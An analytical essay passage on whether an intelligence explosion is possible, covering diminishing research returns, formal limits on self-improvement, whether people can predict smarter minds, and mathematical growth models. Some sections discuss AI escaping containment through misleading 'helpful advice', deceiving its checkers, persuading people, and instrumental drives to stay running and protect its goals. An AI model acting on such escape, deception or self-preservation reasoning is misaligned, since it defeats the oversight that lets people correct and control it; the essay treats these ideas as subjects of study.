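Ordinary exponential growth may not be enough for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Believers in an explosion therefore usually assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

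He compares it to a famous failed forecast from 1960, when world population was growing so fast that a group of researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to it that reached infinity in 2026. The population is now a little over eight billion, and the United Nations has projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. The forecast is a good warning against extending a curve just because it fits the past. But population growth slowed largely because people had fewer children as they got richer, and it's hard to see why AI companies would want fewer AI researchers as they got richer.

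Thorstad's most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without restocking it. You soon catch the fish near the surface, and the ones left are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than forty new medicines approved in the United States for every billion dollars of research, after adjusting for inflation. By the 2000s they got less than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AIs doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

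Thorstad is probably right about that, but it doesn't settle whether progress slows. In one of his own examples, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, yet chips kept doubling in power because companies put in enough extra money and people. Thorstad calls this unsustainable, and for human researchers it may be. In a self-improving loop, though, the progress itself would supply the extra researchers.

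FAI's *The limits to explosive growth* describes a debate among economists about falling research productivity, which seems to undercut forecasts of explosive growth. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises slowly enough. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the present self-improvement loop would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. AI researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and thinking alone can't produce them.

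Thorstad also argues that intelligence doesn't grow in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had kept pace, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reserve modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

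However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess and Go players measure strength in Elo points, and every 400 points of advantage over an opponent multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. If a program gains Elo points at a steady rate, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. Neither scale is the true measure of intelligence. For self-improvement, we would need to know how much faster a better model does AI research, which a chess rating doesn't measure. Genewein and colleagues cite an international review which found that progress on many AI tests had been speeding up. But effective computing power was growing exponentially at the time, so that finding doesn't show that capability keeps up with computing power.

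Thorstad is more convincing about Chalmers's example of Alan Turing. Turing worked before anyone had made the easy discoveries in computing, when you would least expect diminishing returns.

The strength of the case also depends on how big an explosion has to be. Thorstad disputes that machines will exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His arguments do much less to rule out a much smaller burst that squeezed ten years of ordinary AI progress into one, which would still be an enormous event.

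### Theorems and practical obstacles

Some critics go further and argue that mathematics or physics makes unlimited self-improvement impossible. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) collects many such limits. Some are proved results, and others are practical difficulties, which are more troubling.

Two limits apply to self-improvement, but neither is much of an obstacle to a machine that starts near the human level. Physics limits how much computing a given amount of matter and energy can do, and some tasks have a natural ceiling. For example, researchers have solved checkers completely, so nobody will ever improve on the best program.

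Rice's theorem, which looks more threatening, proves that no procedure can examine every possible program and decide correctly whether it has a given property, such as being very intelligent. An AI therefore couldn't search all programs and reliably recognise the intelligent ones, but an engineer only needs to test the few she has designed. Löb's theorem implies that a consistent formal system of any real power can't prove that everything it proves is true. That would be a problem for an AI that insisted on proving its successor reliable before switching it on, but not for one that relied on experiments.

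Yampolskiy also reports a proof by Mahoney that self-improving software gains very little information. Information here means algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest description that would produce the program. To describe the millionth version of a self-improving program, you need only the first version and the number one million, which takes about twenty binary digits to write down. In general, the added complexity after *n* rounds grows only like log *n*. But a program with a short description can still be very skilled. For example, a short learning program can become a superhuman Go player if it practises enough. The result also covers only a closed system, while an AI that runs experiments or reads new data gets information from outside.

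A short argument that self-improvement is impossible by definition confuses what a program can do now with what it can do after rewriting itself. According to the argument, if a program rewrites itself and then solves a problem it couldn't solve before, the rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along. By the same reasoning, a person who can't read French could never learn to. The argument doesn't help us estimate how much a real system might gain.

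The practical obstacles are harder to dismiss. An optimising compiler is a program that turns source code into something a computer can run and makes it faster. Applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. An AI that keeps using the same method could stall in the same way. It may also be unable to tell whether a change is an improvement. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, there has to be a way to decide which matters more, and nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Small bugs could build up unnoticed over many generations. An AI's complexity might also grow faster than its intelligence, leaving it unable to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works.

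A system might avoid that last problem by judging its successors on their results without fully understanding them, which is mostly how AI companies work now. Relying on results makes the testing problem more important. Yampolskiy thinks recursive self-improvement has not been proven possible, but he also thinks present systems are probably very far from the ultimate limits. A process that reached those limits and stopped could still produce what looks to us like a superintelligence.

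Yampolskiy also pointed out that after enough rounds of rewriting, almost none of the original code would be left, so it isn't obvious what "self" has been improving. He suggested avoiding the question by letting RSI stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement".

### What is the "self"?

Eryk Salvaggio's article for Tech Policy Press, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), starts from how companies now train their models to write code and do mathematics. A model tries many problems, a program checks its answers, and further training makes the kind of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio accepts that the resulting gains are real. But they come from tasks a computer can mark, so they don't show that models are improving at everything else that AI research requires.

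On this view, the "self" that improves includes not only the model but also the checking program and usually the people who decided what was worth checking. Salvaggio quotes a technical paper, which states that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." Without a fresh source of judgement, he expects many copies of the same model to repeat and distort what they already contain, like a microphone placed next to its own speaker. He cites an experiment in which AI agents working on open-ended research questions failed to give up approaches that clearly weren't working.

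AlphaZero shows that a closed loop doesn't always end in noise. Its self-play worked because the rules of each game determined who had won. AI research has some similar signals, such as whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. Salvaggio's objection therefore applies mainly to the parts of research that lack such a signal, such as choosing which question to ask. If those parts stay hard to automate, the loop can't run entirely without people. Self-sustaining acceleration would still be possible, though the human work might become the bottleneck. The failures of present agents are also poor evidence of what later ones will be able to do.

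### How fast institutions can move

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their main claim, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), is that how quickly people and organisations change will shape the pace of AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. This position doesn't depend on AI stalling on open-ended tasks. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence.

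The 2026 position differs in emphasis from some earlier scepticism because it allows for much faster technical progress. Genewein and colleagues associate Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 work with the idea that AI may be a "normal technology", about as important as the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt to. Even with faster progress, a hospital still has to decide whether to trust a new system, retrain its staff and work out who is responsible when something goes wrong. Making the model a thousand times cheaper doesn't make these steps a thousand times quicker.

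Luuk's simulations give some support to the idea that waiting for permission removes much of the advantage of greater intelligence. In the digital version, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one, but only 2.8 times as fast when some steps required authorisation. The delays affected the ordinary agent less because it was already wasting much of its time on bad ideas.

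The argument that institutions slow AI down applies much better to medicine or law than to AI research, because an AI company needs few outside permissions to let its models work on their successors, and competition gives it a strong reason to hurry. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan could be right about how slowly AI spreads through the economy even if an intelligence explosion were already under way inside a few companies. They want governments and other institutions to reform, and consider society's ability to withstand shocks the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Society would need that defence more if the explosion were fast, but would have less time to build it.

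## Whether people can reason about minds smarter than their own

To prepare for superintelligence, any institution needs some idea of what a superintelligence would do. Some writers on the Singularity think nobody can have such an idea, because people can't reason about minds smarter than their own. That claim can mean four things: people can't imitate a smarter mind, can't predict its particular actions, can't understand those actions afterwards, or can't place any bounds on what it will do.

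An ordinary chess player can't play as a grandmaster does, and he often can't predict her next move. But he can usually follow the move if she explains it after the game, and he knows from the start that her bishops will stay on the diagonals and that she will almost certainly win. He can't imitate or reliably predict her, but he can still understand her explanations and foresee her limits and the likely result. Someone who thinks a superintelligence would be completely opaque has to show that a bigger gap in ability would rule out those last two as well.

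### Vinge's wall

Vinge first faced this problem as a young science-fiction writer. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose intelligence scientists have raised, and the natural sequel would have been about the first human to get the same treatment. He never wrote it, but he sent a similar story to the magazine editor John Campbell. Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else," as Vinge recalls in the passage that opens Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

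Campbell had a point, since a writer who wants to show a genius thinking has to supply the thoughts. If the character is only slightly cleverer than the author, there are tricks, such as spending a week on a reply that the character gives in a second, or planting the clues that the detective later finds. No trick would supply the reasoning of a superintelligence. But a novelist could describe what such a character achieved, so the story supports only the claim about imitation. That claim is close to true by definition, because a person who could do everything a superintelligence does would be one.

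By 1993 Vinge was claiming much more. He reports that more and more writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, felt "an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to set the unknowable millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations led to it soon.

Vinge's best argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of superhuman mind. A weakly superhuman mind is a human-like mind running faster, while a strongly superhuman one is better in some deeper way. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run fast enough to live through a thousand years of a dog's experience, would ever reach a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind. Strongly superhuman minds might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to fit the problem. He argued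 that our ideas of good and evil might not fit such a world, because they assume separate minds that stay much the same.

The dog example makes it plausible that intelligence depends on more than speed, but it doesn't show that there is a further step above humans as large as the one between dogs and humans. Vinge also reasons quite confidently about faster minds. To show that people couldn't keep a superhuman mind locked up, he asks you to imagine being confined to your house by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. A year of your thinking would take about half a minute of their time, and sooner or later you would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He may be right, but he is claiming a limit on what people could make a smarter mind do, and nobody could know of such a limit if smarter minds were wholly unknowable.

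In a mailing-list message, *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996), Yudkowsky tried to describe what the deeper difference between minds might be. He quotes the definition of smartness from *Staring Into The Singularity*, which says that a mind's smartness depends on what it finds obvious, what it finds obvious in retrospect, what it can invent and what it can comprehend. He then imagines an upgrade called a Perceptual Transcend, after which everything the old mind could invent is obvious to the new one, and everything the old mind could comprehend is obvious in retrospect. A rough analogy is reading, where a child works out a word letter by letter and an adult sees the whole word. After a Perceptual Transcend, a mind would take in all of human knowledge as we take in a picture, and could use it as raw material for further thoughts.

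This account is more definite than Vinge's, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had thought of the upgrade in about thirty seconds, and he left open whether it would produce any new kind of thought. He also kept making predictions, even though *Staring* was supposed to explain why discussing life after the Singularity was futile. In the mailing-list message, he argued that superintelligences would be ethical, because a mind that questions all its goals would look for a goal that justifies itself. He later gave up that view. In 1998 he published *Singularity Analysis*, which offers "educated guesses" about life after the Singularity.

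Vinge also weakened his claim somewhat. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to criticise the Singularity idea in 1998, and thirteen did. Vinge answered them and then joined a two-week open discussion. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson, in *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims* (1998), found it hard to object much to that. Vinge still kept the comparison with animals. In a 2008 interview, reproduced in David Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he put himself closer to the event-horizon view than most people and remarked that a goldfish couldn't understand what he and his interviewer were doing there.

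Vinge also agreed, in *Singularity: Vinge on "horizon" v "singularity"* (1998), that someone who became superhuman would experience the change more as a horizon, which recedes as you move towards it. So on his view, how much of the future someone can foresee depends partly on whether they have become superhuman.

### What the chess argument proves

Yudkowsky used the chess program Deep Blue to illustrate the best argument that people can't predict a smarter mind's actions. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move in any position could play as well as it does by making the same moves. According to Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky and others explained ideas about advanced AI, to build a program that played better than they did, Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to foresee its moves.

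This is a good argument, but it needs some conditions, and Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* gives two of them. First, the game must be too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a child who has learned the best strategy knows that a superintelligence can do no better than draw. Second, the predictor must work without a machine. A reader of the page objects that a person could technically carry out all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. But Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work, which is too slow to predict its moves during a game.

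Someone with a second copy of the program could do much better by giving it the same position and watching what it does. Engineers do something similar when they test an AI model before releasing it. They are observing the model rather than out-thinking it, and the method works only for situations they have thought of and can reproduce.

The argument also concerns predicting every move. A weak player can foresee many of a grandmaster's moves, such as recapturing a queen. But someone who guesses each move correctly nine times out of ten, with each guess independent of the others, has about a 1.5% chance of foreseeing all forty of her moves in a game, and one wrong guess may be enough to lose it. A person can therefore predict most of a smarter player's moves and still play much worse.

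Outside chess, the same argument rules out predictions detailed enough to use as instructions, but it gives little reason to doubt vaguer ones. If you could predict the exact formula of a drug that a brilliant chemist will invent next year, you would already have the drug. But you could predict that she will find a drug for malaria without knowing how to make it.

### Predicting the result without the moves

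Vaguer predictions about smarter minds can be very reliable. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that intelligence combines unpredictable actions with predictable outcomes, which is odd because we usually predict an outcome by working out the steps that lead to it. For example, as a chess program improves, its human opponent becomes less sure of its next move and more sure of losing. Arbital's term for this state of mind is Vingean uncertainty.

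An imaginary program called RandomBlue shows how this differs from ordinary ignorance. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down the probability you assign to each legal move. If there are twenty and you have no idea which it will choose, you give each 5%. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using your probabilities. You therefore assign the same probabilities to both programs' next moves, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

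You also react in opposite ways to surprising moves from the two players. If RandomBlue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, and you can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes the same move, it has rated that move above the ones you expected, so it has probably found something you missed. Your list of probabilities therefore doesn't include your belief that Deep Blue's moves are good. Your beliefs about the two players can differ in this way only because you can't calculate where every sequence of moves would lead.

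This refutes the claim that people can know nothing about smarter minds, at least when they know what the mind is trying to do and have evidence that it is good at it. The outcome also has to depend on skill, which it doesn't at a fair roulette wheel. If two superhuman chess programs play each other, a spectator may have no idea which will win. And if nobody knows a superintelligence's goals, people can confidently predict that it will achieve them and still know very little about what will happen to themselves.

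A self-improving AI faces the same problem. It has to approve the design of a smarter successor without knowing what the successor will do. Deep Blue's programmers were in the same position, but they could see how their program searched for moves and scored positions, so they had good reason to believe it would play to win. An engineer who trains a language model has less evidence about its goals, because nobody wrote them into its weights by hand.

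### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turns the chess argument into a general proof about superintelligence. He sets out to show that people can't "precisely and consistently" predict its specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
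3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

He repeated it a year later in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). The proof is valid if the supposition means that a person can predict *every* decision in time to use the prediction. But refuting that supposition shows only that each person would get at least one prediction wrong. It doesn't show whether people would be wrong about one decision in a million or nearly all of them.

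The second step has the same gap as the chess argument, because a prediction that takes a thousand years, or comes from running a copy of the system, doesn't let a person act as the superintelligence would. The third step assumes that anyone who makes the same decisions is equally smart. That is reasonable if we judge intelligence by behaviour, as Chalmers does, but the person would have to match the superintelligence at everything, not just at simple games like noughts and crosses.

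The fourth step treats smartness as a single scale, on which every superintelligence stands above every person. In a chess story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), a character called Tessa gives a better picture of Elo ratings. There are really many small differences in skill across the positions that come up in play, most of them pointing the same way, and the rating is a straight line that people imagine through them. Nearly all the differences between a superintelligence and a person would presumably favor the superintelligence. This makes the proof's conclusion very likely, but people could still predict a superintelligence well in some areas. The proof is also about individuals, whereas the people trying to predict a superintelligence would probably work in large groups and use computers.

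Yampolskiy accepts that his result doesn't rule out statistical predictions that are better than chance, but he concludes that unpredictability makes completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from the proof, because an action that nobody predicted may still be harmless. Engineers build safe boilers without predicting the path of each steam molecule. Yampolskiy makes a similar comparison with atoms, and cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on simple computer worlds called cellular automata. The only way to find out exactly what some of these will do is to run them, but Israeli and Goldenfeld found that people could still predict the large-scale behaviour of some of them by ignoring the small details.

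The lack of a shortcut for predicting behavior is not unique to intelligent systems. A very stupid program can be impossible to predict without running it, and nobody can say exactly where a housefly will go next. A superintelligence would differ in that its unpredictable actions would be effective.

### What its goals would give away

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that advanced AI systems with very different goals would all tend to try to stay in operation, protect their goals from change, acquire resources and improve themselves. Bostrom developed this into the idea of instrumental convergence. For example, a machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paper clips would both get more done with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off.

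If this is right, people can form expectations about a smarter mind without knowing its final goal. Arbital gives the example of explorers who find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but they recognise that its metal pipes keep a stable shape and its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently. So people can sometimes understand parts of a superior design once they see it, because every designer has to deal with the same physics.

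Bostrom made bolder predictions as early as the 1998 discussion, in a comment that Yampolskiy quotes. He thought a superintelligence would spread through space in a sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing superintelligences, people could use economics to predict some of their behaviour. He also thought that people would create these minds or become them, and that the superintelligence would arrange the world to fit its creators' values, so one might predict the future by asking what those values will be.

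The last suggestion has held up least well because it assumes that creators can give a machine the values they intend. When a model learns from enormous amounts of data, it isn't obvious which values it has picked up. The argument about shared goals is more robust because it doesn't need that assumption, but it applies only to systems that pursue goals over long periods. More computers would be much less useful to a system that answers a question and stops.

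Reasoning from goals therefore counts mainly against the claim that people can't put any bounds on a smarter mind's behavior. It suggests roughly what the mind will try to do but not how, so it doesn't refute the claim that people can't predict in detail what it will do. Yampolskiy's paper on unpredictability itself ends with a broad prediction, that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on the same instrumental goals.

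### Limits on any mind

People can also predict that a superintelligence won't do something if they know that nothing can do it. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who in the 1998 discussion found it ridiculous to claim that nobody can make useful predictions about a world dominated by AI, since we can at least exclude whatever the laws of physics forbid. The usual example is faster-than-light travel. The lack of any sign of aliens is some independent evidence for that limit, because it would be harder to explain if such travel were possible.

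Physics also limits how much any mind can foresee. AI Impacts describes a pinball bouncing between disks, where each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After twelve bounces, an uncertainty the size of an atom has grown to the size of the disks. Measuring the starting position a hundred times more precisely would extend the prediction by fewer than three bounces, and no amount of intelligence would slow the growth of the uncertainty. This limit on prediction doesn't necessarily prevent control, though, because a player who can't predict the ball's path can still hit it with the flippers.

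Other limits are mathematical. Computer scientists have proved that for chess generalised to boards of any size, the number of steps needed to work out who wins from a given position grows exponentially with the size of the board, whatever method is used, including methods nobody has thought of yet. Deep Blue still beat the world champion, because winning a game only requires finding better moves than your opponent. Results like this apply to the hardest cases of a problem and to perfect solutions, but a superintelligence might do very well with good solutions to ordinary cases.

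Such bounds are only as reliable as people's knowledge of the rules. The Arbital writers whom Yampolskiy quotes are confident that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with non-radioactive chemical reagents. They need that qualification because physicists can turn one element into another with nuclear reactions, which a medieval alchemist had no reason to suspect. The same writers point out that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although their brains were the same, and ask why we should be the first generation to know the true laws of the universe.

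They call an agent strongly "cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by using facts we don't know, through strategies we wouldn't recognise as successful even if we saw them in advance. They expect this most in areas that are rich and poorly understood, such as human psychology. That seems right, since we can place firm bounds on what a superintelligence's rockets could do but only very loose ones on how well it could persuade people. Unfortunately, persuasion may matter more, at least at first. Physics and mathematics let us rule some things out, but we can't use them to predict which of the many remaining actions a superintelligence would choose.

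### Checking its answers

People can sometimes understand a smarter mind's answer without being able to find it themselves. For example, it takes a while to find by hand two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication shows that they are right.

Computer scientists distinguish P, the problems a computer can solve quickly, from NP, the problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most believe that some NP problems are not in P, which would mean that checking a solution is sometimes fundamentally easier than finding one. In *Staring*, Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between what a mind can comprehend and what it can invent. He was arguing that some minds could be incomprehensible to people, but the comparison also supports the opposite view, because it implies that people can comprehend much that they could never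 have invented. Experiments with superhuman programs test how much people can learn from them.

People can check that an answer works without understanding why it works. A proof-checking program can confirm every step of a long proof, and a mathematician may then be certain that the theorem is true without knowing why. For some purposes, checking is enough. If a superintelligence designs a bridge, people can test whether it stands up without understanding the design.

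Plans for changing the world are much harder to check. No calculation as simple as multiplying two numbers can show whether a new economic policy will work, and some mistakes are irreversible. Checkers also catch only what they think to look for. In Vinge's example of a prisoner with slow-thinking masters, the masters could confirm that the prisoner's advice was helpful, but they would miss that it also helped him escape. Checking therefore weakens the claim that people can't understand a superintelligence's actions afterwards, but mainly for problems with a clear standard of success. It gives only limited protection against a mind that wants to mislead its checkers, and it doesn't help people imitate that mind or predict what it will propose next.

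### Whether human explanation is universal

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the comparison with dogs and goldfish. In his view, knowledge consists of good explanations, and a creature either can create explanations or can't. Physics Today's review of his 2011 book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, describes the book's theme as the universality of reason that seeks explanations, and its unlimited ability to solve problems. A goldfish can't understand an interview, he thinks, because it has no explanations at all, while people can explain things and so can in principle understand anything that anyone can. *Ep 35*, a Christian Transhumanist Association podcast with Deutsch, summarises the consequence as "no categorical difference" between people and a superintelligent AI.

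Deutsch grants that an AI could have more speed and memory, but thinks people can make up the difference with computers, as they have long done with pencil and paper. In Vinge's terms, he accepts weak superhumanity but denies that there is a strong kind. The subtitle of Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* raises the same question of whether AIs would be smarter or just faster.

Computers are universal in the precise sense that any ordinary computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a LessWrong discussion, includes objections that human brains have limited memory and can't wipe and reload themselves, so people may be stuck with some built-in ways of thinking. One participant adds that carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. As a small child, he says, he could have learned to manipulate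 the symbols of logic without knowing why he was doing it or how it related to anything else.

Another participant, in a second copy of the thread, answers that Deutsch's wording distinguishes understanding from computing. That is a fair defence, but if explaining things takes more than universal computation, the proof that computers are universal can't show that people are universal explainers, and Deutsch needs a separate argument for that. The history of science gives him some support, since people with brains made for life on the savannah have come to understand quantum mechanics. But it can't show that people will eventually understand everything, because we wouldn't be aware of the things we had failed to grasp.

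Even if Deutsch is right, his argument shows only that people can understand a smarter mind's actions afterwards, not that they can predict them. In TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022), he holds that a truly general AI must be able to give unexpected answers, including answers to questions we didn't know to ask.

Following a smarter mind's thoughts could also take too long. As early as 1996, Yudkowsky answered the kind of argument Deutsch makes, writing that human brains could simulate the thoughts of his imagined superintelligences only through billions of years of labour, which made their equivalence as computers "practically irrelevant". Much smaller gaps would also be a problem. If a mind thinks a million times faster than a person, someone retracing one day of its thoughts step by step would need more than 2,700 years.

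However, people don't usually have to retrace every step of a discovery to understand it. Mathematicians took centuries to develop calculus, but students now learn it in a year or two because a good explanation leaves out the dead ends. If a superintelligence's discoveries are like calculus, people could understand many of them after a delay. Other results may depend on millions of small facts that don't reduce to any simple idea, and Deutsch's argument gives no reason to think each of those results has an explanation short enough for a person to read.

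## Mathematical models of self-improvement

How well people could understand a superintelligence matters less if self-improving AI stalls before producing one. That depends on whether AI gets better at research faster than the remaining research gets harder. Computer scientists and economists have modeled this problem mathematically since the 1980s. Their models identify the quantities that determine the outcome, but not the outcome itself. Researchers have begun to estimate some of these quantities from data.

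### What the exponent decides

Let *A* stand for an AI system's capability, or for its efficiency. In the simplest model, the speed at which *A* grows, dA/dt, depends only on how large *A* already is:

dA/dt = kA^r

The constant *k* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* determines how much current capability contributes to further progress. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year, like money earning a fixed rate of interest.

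If *r* is below 1, doubling *A* less than doubles the speed, so *A* keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. If *r* is one half, *A* grows roughly as the square of time. If *r* is 0, the speed doesn't depend on *A*, and *A* grows in a straight line. If *r* is below 0, each equal gain in *A* takes longer than the last.

If *r* is even slightly above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and *A* reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field believes this would happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting eventually, just as exponential growth stops describing bacteria in a dish once food runs low. But it could fit well for a long time first. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years, the percentage growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to the population's size, which corresponds to an *r*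 of about 2.

### Duplication and harder ideas

To work out what *r* should be, recent models start from an equation for research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

*L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is how productive each one is. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in Thorstad's fishing pond. If β is 0.5 and *A* has grown fourfold, the same researchers improve it at half the earlier percentage rate.

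With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth always slows. Jones explained the steady growth of real economies by noting that better technology supported more people, who then did more research.

AI could provide extra researchers much more directly. If AI can do research as well as a person, doubling its efficiency, *A*, lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, as in Ord's labour explosion. The extra researchers multiply the percentage growth rate by 2^λ, but problems also get harder, which divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ exceeds β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if β is larger. In the simpler equation, *r* is 1 + λ − β.

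Small differences between λ and β have large effects. If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of *A* takes about 13% less time than the last. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes about 15% longer. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Time for *A* to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter than the last | 5.8 years |
| 0 | The same as the last | 10 years |
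| −0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 20 years |

In the top row, *A* would reach infinity after about 7.7 years. In the bottom row, progress fades, but AI still becomes a thousand times as efficient within a generation.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated an economic model of AI research and concluded that ideas are probably getting harder to find, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*. That makes an explosion less likely, but to rule one out they would have to show that β is larger than λ.

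### Infinity in four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave a simple example of singular growth in 1985. Suppose that human engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI running on those computers then takes over their work. After the first doubling, the AI engineers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The doublings after that take six months, three months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years, after which computers are infinitely fast.

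In Jones's terms, λ is 1 here because making an engineer faster causes no duplication, and β is 0 because Solomonoff's example assumes that faster chips never get harder to design. Real chip research doesn't work this way, as Thorstad's figures on its falling productivity show. Ord adds that each new generation of chips has needed more money as well as more labour, and that a factory can't switch to a new method instantly.

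If no doubling can take less than three months, roughly the time Forethought allows for training a leading AI model, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one also takes three months. Without this limit, computers would have become infinitely fast by the end of year four. With it, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. Speed still doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold increase, so computers are 512 times as fast by the end of year five and more than 8,000 times as fast a year later.

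### Ord's theorem

Ord mainly objects that the standard equations treat improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain immediately helped to produce the next. In reality, an AI company has to build and train a better model before that model can do any research.

Whether improvements take effect continuously or in steps makes a large difference. If dA/dt = A^2 and *A* starts at 1, it reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead come into use only at the end of each year, and each year adds A^2 to *A*, the yearly values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. *A* grows very fast but remains finite at every date.

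Ord proves that when improvement comes in separate rounds, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
2. The improvements from all the rounds add up to more than any limit.

The proof has three cases. If the lengths of the rounds don't add up to a finite time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so *A* stays finite. If the total time is finite but the improvements have a limit, *A* stays below that limit. If the total time is finite and the improvements have no limit, *A* passes every level before that time ends.

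Growth is singular only if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up without limit. Easily meeting one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The total time still grows without limit, passing four years after 31 rounds and ten years after more than 12,000, so growth isn't singular however much each round adds. If the rounds instead take 1 year, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, infinitely many of them fit into about 20 months. Growth is then singular even if the improvements shrink from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, because their sum has no limit. The length of each round therefore matters more for singular growth than the size of each improvement.

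Ord thinks generation time is highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffold in seconds, but if its underlying model stays the same, it would probably soon run out of useful changes. Designing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

*A* can grow faster than any exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. The equation dA/dt = kA^r doesn't allow this, because any *r* above 1 produces a singularity. The equation dA/dt = A log A does, and it applies, for example, when each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the number of researchers grows. Kurzweil preferred this form in 2003 because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Very few equations behave this way in a continuous model, but when there is a minimum generation time, all growth faster than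 exponential stays finite at any finite time.

Suppose an AI's capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the pattern continued, capability would multiply by about 310 in the first year and by about 80 million over two years, but it would never reach infinity. An economist who had fitted the standard equation would wrongly conclude that it would.

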